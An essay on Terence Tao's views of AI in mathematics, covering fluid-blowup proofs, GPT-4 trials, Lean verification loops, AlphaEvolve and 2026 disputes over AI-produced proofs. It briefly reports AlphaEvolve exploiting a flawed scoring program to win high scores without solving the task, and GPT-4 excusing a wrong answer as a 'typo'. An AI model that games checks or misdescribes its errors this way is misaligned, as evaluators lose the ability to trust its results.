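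Tao reported mixed results. In the best cases the program easily found a counterexample. In others it found only a near miss, which gave a person enough of a hint to construct a counterexample. Often the results were inconclusive, and a failed search is only weak evidence for a conjecture, since the program may have searched in the wrong place.

### Blowup in fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Euler equations are the version without viscosity. A solution blows up if it starts out smooth and becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if d*y*/d*t* = *y*² and *y* starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at time 1. Whether solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems.

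One way to prove blowup is to look for a self-similar solution, which keeps the same shape while it shrinks and speeds up. It has the form

*u*(*x*, *t*) = (1 − *t*)^(−*a*) *U*(*x* / (1 − *t*)^*b*),

where the profile *U* does not depend on time. Substituting this into the original equation gives a simpler equation for *U*. Nobody expects a formula for the solution, but a good enough approximation can be the basis of a proof. In the same way, 1.4142² is slightly less than 2 and 1.4143² is slightly more, so an exact square root of 2 must lie between the two numbers. For a fluid equation, the mathematician bounds the error of the approximate profile and shows that the equation is stable near it. A fixed-point theorem can then guarantee that an exact profile lies nearby.

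Yongji Wang, Ching-Yao Lai, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Tristan Buckmaster proposed using a physics-informed neural network to find the approximate profile. Training such a network requires no solved examples, because the loss function measures how badly the network's output violates the equation and its boundary conditions. Tao writes that this approach can be faster than traditional methods, which divide space into a grid, and may be less prone to numerical instability. The proof requires only a rigorous bound on the error of the function the network produced, so mathematicians do not have to trust the network itself.

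At about the same time, however, Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou used more traditional numerical methods and were first to prove blowup for the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, a simplified model for the three-dimensional Euler equations. Tao concluded that the two approaches complement each other. He imagined a mathematician proposing the form of the blowup, a network finding a rough solution, and traditional numerics refining it until the rigorous argument applied.

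Tao's article described the Navier–Stokes problem itself as "out of reach". In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported results that challenged AI's promise in this area. On 7 September, Levent Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup for the three-dimensional Euler equations with a smooth external force. Tao (2026) called the proof "a remarkable achievement" and noted that its arguments contained significant AI input.

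OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes result the next day, which led to a dispute over credit. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents produced the result, using a model not available to the public. The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* also includes an external force. For every positive viscosity, some smooth force, zero outside a bounded region of space and time, makes a fluid starting from rest reach unbounded velocity in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

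Any flow satisfies the equations if one defines the force as whatever is left over. The hard part is keeping this force smooth while the velocity goes to infinity. OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex, in which fluid spirals towards an axis and escapes along it in both directions. The volume of the core shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows, so its kinetic energy tends to zero. The force needed to sustain this flow would become infinite in a ring around the core. Small oscillating pulses in the ring carry momentum in a way that cancels the infinite part, and further corrections leave a smooth force.

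The official prize statement allows an external force in a proof of blowup, so this settled the problem as written. Most experts wanted an answer without an external force. On 21 September, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians had already proved that OpenAI's method could not be extended to the unforced case.

The unforced version is no longer open either. On 20 November, Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved blowup without a force and formalized the proof in Lean. They built an approximate solution numerically and used perturbation theory to turn it into an exact one. Their solution is discretely self-similar, meaning it repeats its shape at a sequence of ever smaller scales. Tao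 called this approach one of the expected paths. It is close to the one in his 2024 article, although there the AI supplied only the approximate solution and people did the rest.

These results provide proof, but mathematicians also wanted understanding. In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog about OpenAI's September result, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and build on. They argue that a problem isn't really solved until it has both. In the past, a logical proof was usually intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first understanding its main ideas.

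Their distinction is useful, but understanding can come later. By November, Lei and Ren (2026) had completed a two-part account of OpenAI's proof in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. They meant it to be readable and accessible, and claimed no original mathematics. Tao ranked the November results by how "digested" they were. The unforced Euler proof was already human-readable, while the Navier–Stokes paper needed more work before it was a properly written proof.

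### Tao's trials of GPT-4

Tao's article discusses language models mainly through GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He takes two examples from a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. In one, GPT-4 gave a complete and correct proof of a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad that was not in its training data. In the other, GPT-4 was asked to compute 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. It answered 120, then wrote a step-by-step justification that arrived at the correct answer, 92. When asked about the discrepancy, it called the first answer a "typo".

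In one of his own experiments, Tao asked GPT-4 how to calculate the rate at which certain unlikely outcomes become less likely. For example, the chance of getting at least 60% heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin falls roughly like *e*^(−0.02*n*). Cramér's theorem gives this rate, but Tao avoided the usual keywords to see whether GPT-4 would find the theorem without them. It produced what he called "mathematical nonsense", although the answer mentioned the logarithmic moment generating function, which is central to the theorem.

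In another, more successful experiment, Tao asked for ways to prove a combinatorial identity. Most of the suggestions were generic or things he had already considered, but one was to use generating functions, a technique he had overlooked, and it solved his problem fairly quickly. A generating function stores a sequence as the coefficients of a power series. For instance, (1 + *x*)ⁿ stores the binomial coefficients, and setting *x* = 1 shows that they add up to 2ⁿ. Tao thought the same list of suggestions would have been of little use to a novice, who could not have told which one was worth trying.

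Tao found GPT-4 most useful for writing basic code and tidying messy data, such as unsorted references. GitHub Copilot, which completes partly written code, also helped him write LaTeX and Lean. In one note, after he had split an integral into three parts and estimated the first, Copilot suggested a completely correct estimate of the second.

Such trials are a poor guide to current models. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

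### Language models with a proof checker

Tao's preferred remedy for hallucination was a loop between a language model and a proof assistant. For example, a model trying to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even may try `Nat.even_add`, a theorem from Mathlib whose name sounds right. But that theorem states that a sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd, so Lean won't accept it by itself as a proof that two even numbers have an even sum. The error message goes back to the model, which can then try `Even.add`, the theorem it needs.

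This loop makes even an unreliable model useful. If each attempt at a lemma had an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. Without a checker, a person would have to find the few correct proofs among hundreds of wrong ones. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the error messages are partly meant to prevent this. In 2024, Tao thought the method was suitable for short, simple proofs. The Riemann hypothesis proof shows how far it has come since then. Williams reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers.

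The loop cannot guarantee a faithful translation of an argument written in ordinary language. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Anders Hansen and his co-authors prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it does not rule out good translations of typical papers, and their examples of mistranslation are more worrying in practice.

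### Program search: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Some problems don't need a full proof assistant because a short program can score any proposed answer. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023 with Ellenberg as a co-author, uses this approach on problems in combinatorics and computer science. The language model writes a program that constructs an example, rather than writing the example itself. A computer runs the program and scores the result. The best programs go into the prompt for the next round, and low-scoring ones are dropped.

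FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be explained with the card game SET. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, each with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are either all the same or all different in each feature. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such triple, and the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians also study versions with more features. With eight, the largest known cap set had 496 elements until FunSearch found one with 512.

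Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extends the method to larger programs. Bogdan Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Sometimes the system developed programs that searched for a good construction in a fixed case, such as a particular number of points. At other times it looked for a program that worked in every case, which could suggest a general formula.

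AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer for most of the problems and improved on it for several, but refuted no major open conjecture. The team combined three systems on a problem about sets in a finite geometry that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction, Deep Think wrote a proof that it worked in general, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean.

AlphaEvolve was also good at exploiting flaws in the scoring. One task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first scoring program treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many vertices in almost the same place and got a high score without solving the problem. Tao and his colleagues had to put considerable effort into writing scoring programs that resisted such tricks, for example by using exact or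 interval arithmetic.

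## Tao's expectations, his critics and the events of 2025 and 2026

In his 2024 article, Tao expected mathematicians to have "a valuable assistant" in the near future. It would suggest ideas, filter out errors, and take over routine case checking, numerical experiments and literature searches, leaving people free to explore the high-level concepts. He did not expect "the science-fiction conception" of AI, a superintelligence that solves complex problems on its own, any time soon.

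He was more tentative about the longer term. He hoped that a mathematician might eventually explain a result to an AI in ordinary language and get back a formally verified first draft of a paper. The AI would formalize each step and ask the author about anything unclear. He also thought AI could change the scale of research on partial differential equations, where a paper typically studies one or two equations. A mathematician might instead work out an argument for one equation and let AI adapt it to hundreds of related ones.

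The article gives no dates, but Tao had given one a year earlier in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023), an essay for a Microsoft anthology. He expected that the AI of about 2026 would be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematics and many other fields, if people used it properly and combined it with formal proof checkers, internet search and symbolic mathematics software. He also predicted "embarrassing mistakes, controversies, painful disruptions, heated debates, and hasty decisions."

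### Two critics

The *Notices* article drew criticism from opposite directions as soon as it appeared online in late 2024. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher who had moved from Google to Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote on Twitter that he had talked with Tao at length some months before. He considered Tao knowledgeable and forward-looking for a mathematician, but "out of touch" with what was coming. Szegedy had once expected a superhuman AI mathematician in about 2029, but now expected one in 2026 and thought even 2025 was possible.

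Tao's article already contained a strong argument for Szegedy's view. The loop he described between a language model and a proof assistant needs no human to mark its work, so an AI system can practise on its own and learn from its successes. Anyone who expected the loop to keep improving with more computing power had good reason to expect AI to prove much harder theorems within a few years.

In *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, published in Silicon Reckoner, the mathematician Michael Harris quotes Szegedy's remarks and calls Szegedy's timeline "exceedingly optimistic". He also criticizes Tao, who had written that he saw no reason why a certain kind of automation would not be achievable "as technology advances". Harris objects that this makes technology sound like a self-driving bulldozer and leaves out the people in companies who decide what to build. He thinks these people mainly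 want a large return on investment and a good position in a future arms race. If mathematicians talk as though nobody directs technology, they are unlikely to ask whether the values of their profession will survive.

The article also never mentions AI's environmental impact. Harris would require grant proposals for mechanizing mathematics to include energy, carbon and water ratings, like those on new appliances.

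Harris disliked the term "project manager" too, and suggested "team leader" or "orchestra conductor". He also objected to Tao's model itself, in which some contributors would work on individual pieces without the expertise to understand the whole project. Tao saw this as a way to let people without advanced training take part in research, like the volunteers who record wildlife for biologists. The model reminded Harris of Gaspard de Prony, who organized the mass calculation of logarithm tables and marvelled that the workers with the most limited intelligence made the fewest errors. Harris also cited a history that describes automation as a largely successful effort to transfer control of production from the people who operate machines to the people who own them.

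Harris found partial answers in a lecture Tao gave at London's Science Museum in July 2024. Tao acknowledged that academics could not compete with private industry in developing the biggest models, and that current models used a lot of energy. He wanted research into lighter models that could run on a laboratory computer, and thought public funding could help. When the moderator pointed out that professional incentives discourage this division of labour, Tao replied that funding agencies would have to find new ways to measure contributions. Harris was disappointed that Tao did not ask how society might be organized so that academics could compete. Lighter models would use less energy and reduce dependence on industry, but they would not make proving someone else's lemmas more rewarding.

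### The results of 2026

Tao's forecast of an AI assistant came true first. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), published in March, he had moved from cautious experiments with AI to regular use over the previous year or so. He was using ChatGPT to generate images and code for his research, including a paper on the prime factors of consecutive integers. In September 2024, an earlier model had seemed to him like a mediocre graduate student. OpenAI has an interest in telling this story, but Tao described similar habits to a Harvard audience in November 2026. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that he uses AI for most of his coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself.

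His doubts about autonomous AI lasted until the same spring. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that resolving deep conjectures was still "out of reach of a completely autonomous AI". Six months later, OpenAI's agents produced the forced Navier–Stokes result. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of further results. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari (2026) counts more than 700 papers and calls the release "a watershed in the history of mathematics". In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes counts 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

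Tao had expected a different division of work in 2024, when he thought people would supply the concepts and AI would help with the checking. In the slides for his October lecture *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he wrote that anyone with enough computing power and access to the leading models could now solve many open problems once thought difficult. More and more often, the person prompting the AI needed no special expertise.

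The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous case. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex values of *s*. Apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, the hypothesis places every zero of this function at a value of *s* with real part ½. This limits how far the primes can stray from the prime number theorem. One standard form of the theorem estimates that there are about 78,628 primes up to a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

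√*x* · ln *x* / (8π).

For a million, this bound is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with a simpler setting, then steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

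Szegedy was largely right about the speed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that even a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in 2035. The mathematician Kit Yates believes people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

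Szegedy's date was about right for proving theorems, but too early for the rest of a mathematician's work. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, but many October results came from a single prompt each. Tao pointed out that autumn that most problems at the frontier were still unsolved, even with massive computation. That is no evidence against Szegedy, since humans had not solved them either. But mathematicians also have to explain things. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Tao told the Harvard audience that AI still could not write a good textbook.

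The same distinction applies to Tao's "trustworthy co-author". With a proof assistant, AI can now be trusted to prove a theorem correctly, as he predicted. But a co-author is also expected to write clearly and cite earlier work. Calegari admires some "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers, but he calls the papers "atrociously written" and says they break the community's rules on attribution and some are wrong. Tao's hope for AI-drafted papers with formal verification has come true with much the same shortcomings.

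Tao's hope of studying hundreds of equations at once has not yet come true. The Equational Theories Project compared thousands of laws, but these were far simpler than the equations he had in mind. In November 2026 he still described the idea as a future possibility. He compared mathematicians to doctors who can study only individual cases, and said that applying one method to a thousand problems was something "we can't do" now. In 2024 studying many problems at once had seemed more realistic than an AI that could solve famous problems by itself.

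### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Tao was already shifting his attention from what AI could prove to what people would learn from it. In their March paper, Klowden and Tao estimate that a formal proof takes five to ten times as long to write as an informal one, compared with about 20 times in Tao's 2024 estimate. But they worry that, even if formalization becomes faster, an AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but offer little insight. Experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before checking the details. A good proof usually shows them which steps are crucial, why the strategy succeeds and where else it might apply.

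In July, Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Yisu (2026), in *AI × LEARNING*, summarizes its theme as a move "from proof scarcity to proof abundance". Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that he urged the field to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values. He was already making this argument before the quarrel with OpenAI in September.

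That quarrel began the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of serious misconduct when he announced the Euler result he and Alpöge had obtained. Alpöge works for one of OpenAI's competitors, so the dispute was not simply between academics and industry.

On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists published a declaration, which he posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It names no company. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They complain that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They also fear for the way mathematicians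 pass on ideas. A new method normally goes through years of talks and simplification before it is fit for a textbook, and this depends on people willing to do the work. Tao regretted that the group had not consulted more widely, but they had felt the matter was too urgent.

He developed the argument in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, which was originally planned for May as "Machine Assisted Proof". In the accompanying post, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he explains that recent events had changed the talk significantly, though Caltech's website still showed the old title and abstract.

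His slides start from the assumption that proofs are scarce. For most of history, solving an open problem was difficult and rare, and mathematicians built their institutions and incentives around this. But mathematics proved unusually suitable for machine learning, because proofs are objectively verifiable, they need no physical experiment, and much of the literature is available in digital form. AI companies therefore invested heavily in solving problems, and proofs are becoming abundant. Much the same features of mathematics made Szegedy's forecast plausible in 2024.

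Tao argues that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. It was a good proxy when proofs were scarce, because someone who solved a famous problem had usually developed new ideas that others could learn. Universities that hired the best problem-solvers were therefore also hiring people who understood something new. An AI can now solve a problem without anyone gaining that understanding, so rewarding solutions alone no longer encourages it. Tao considers further "blind optimization" of problem-solving actively harmful. The Riemann proof, six weeks later, was an extreme example. Kakaes thought mathematicians would probably accept it before anyone understood it.

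One remedy, proposed in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (Sanderson, 2026), is to give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026), argues that people will still be essential for choosing questions, providing key ideas and developing understanding. But three weeks later, Claude's suggestion in the Riemann proof showed that people are no longer the only source of key ideas. Klowden and Tao had warned in March against defending human mathematics with an ever-shrinking list of things AI cannot do.

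By this point, Tao had moved closer to Harris. The declaration he signed states that the outcome depends largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology", which is very nearly Harris's point about the bulldozer. Klowden and Tao also discuss problems that Tao had ignored in his article. They compare the AI companies to the railway barons of the nineteenth century, describe the burden on people who live near data centres, and call for publicly funded models.

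Tao and Harris still disagree about the division of labour. Klowden and Tao imagine that some mathematicians may specialize in using AI to prove results under a senior colleague's direction, although they think everyone should stay broadly familiar with the other stages. This is close to the hierarchy Harris objected to. Tao also wants AI tools to help sustain the mathematical community in "Math 2.0", so he objects to what the companies are optimizing for, whereas Harris is at least as concerned with who owns the machines. The Riemann announcement partly supported Harris's concern, since Alpöge wrote that its timing was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

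There is still a good case for the companies' work. A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Number theorists have published many results that assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the version Alpöge proved now hold unconditionally. Releasing the proof in Lean also let others check it in a day, whereas checking a result of this importance would normally take months. People can still look for a better explanation, and they now know that the theorem is true.

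Calegari thinks mathematicians should not be sad about the results, despite his complaints about OpenAI's papers. He points out that the October release barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking different parts of number theory. Even solving all of them would not "solve" number theory, he argues, any more than the periodic table solved chemistry. He would rather mathematicians focus on hiring, publishing and training, which they control, than on the behaviour of trillion-dollar companies. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds the community's responses generally positive in tone, although everyone expects daily professional life to change.

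These arguments are a stronger reply to the fear that mathematics is over than to Tao's complaint about incentives. If companies gain prestige from being first to a famous result, they have little reason to spend months making the proof readable. A young mathematician who does that work may get little credit for it under the present system.

### Wider risks

Tao has said much less about dangers beyond mathematics. During the 2023 workshop, someone on Mastodon asked him about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Tao replied that numerous lower-grade, AI-assisted malware attacks were a more substantial and nearer threat than "some theoretical grand attack on our civilization as a whole". He thought experience defending against these would help protect against a larger attack. The questioner pointed out that a laboratory might build a dangerously capable system before anyone had much practice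 with the smaller attacks.

In March 2026, Klowden and Tao wrote that it was "all too easy" to see how AI could become a "species-wide existential threat", though they mainly discuss jobs and inequality. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president that the speed of AI development should cause serious worry. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see this speed without relying on AI companies' claims. In a note above Green's post, Tao wrote that he supported the letter. He is a corresponding Fellow but was not eligible to sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry.
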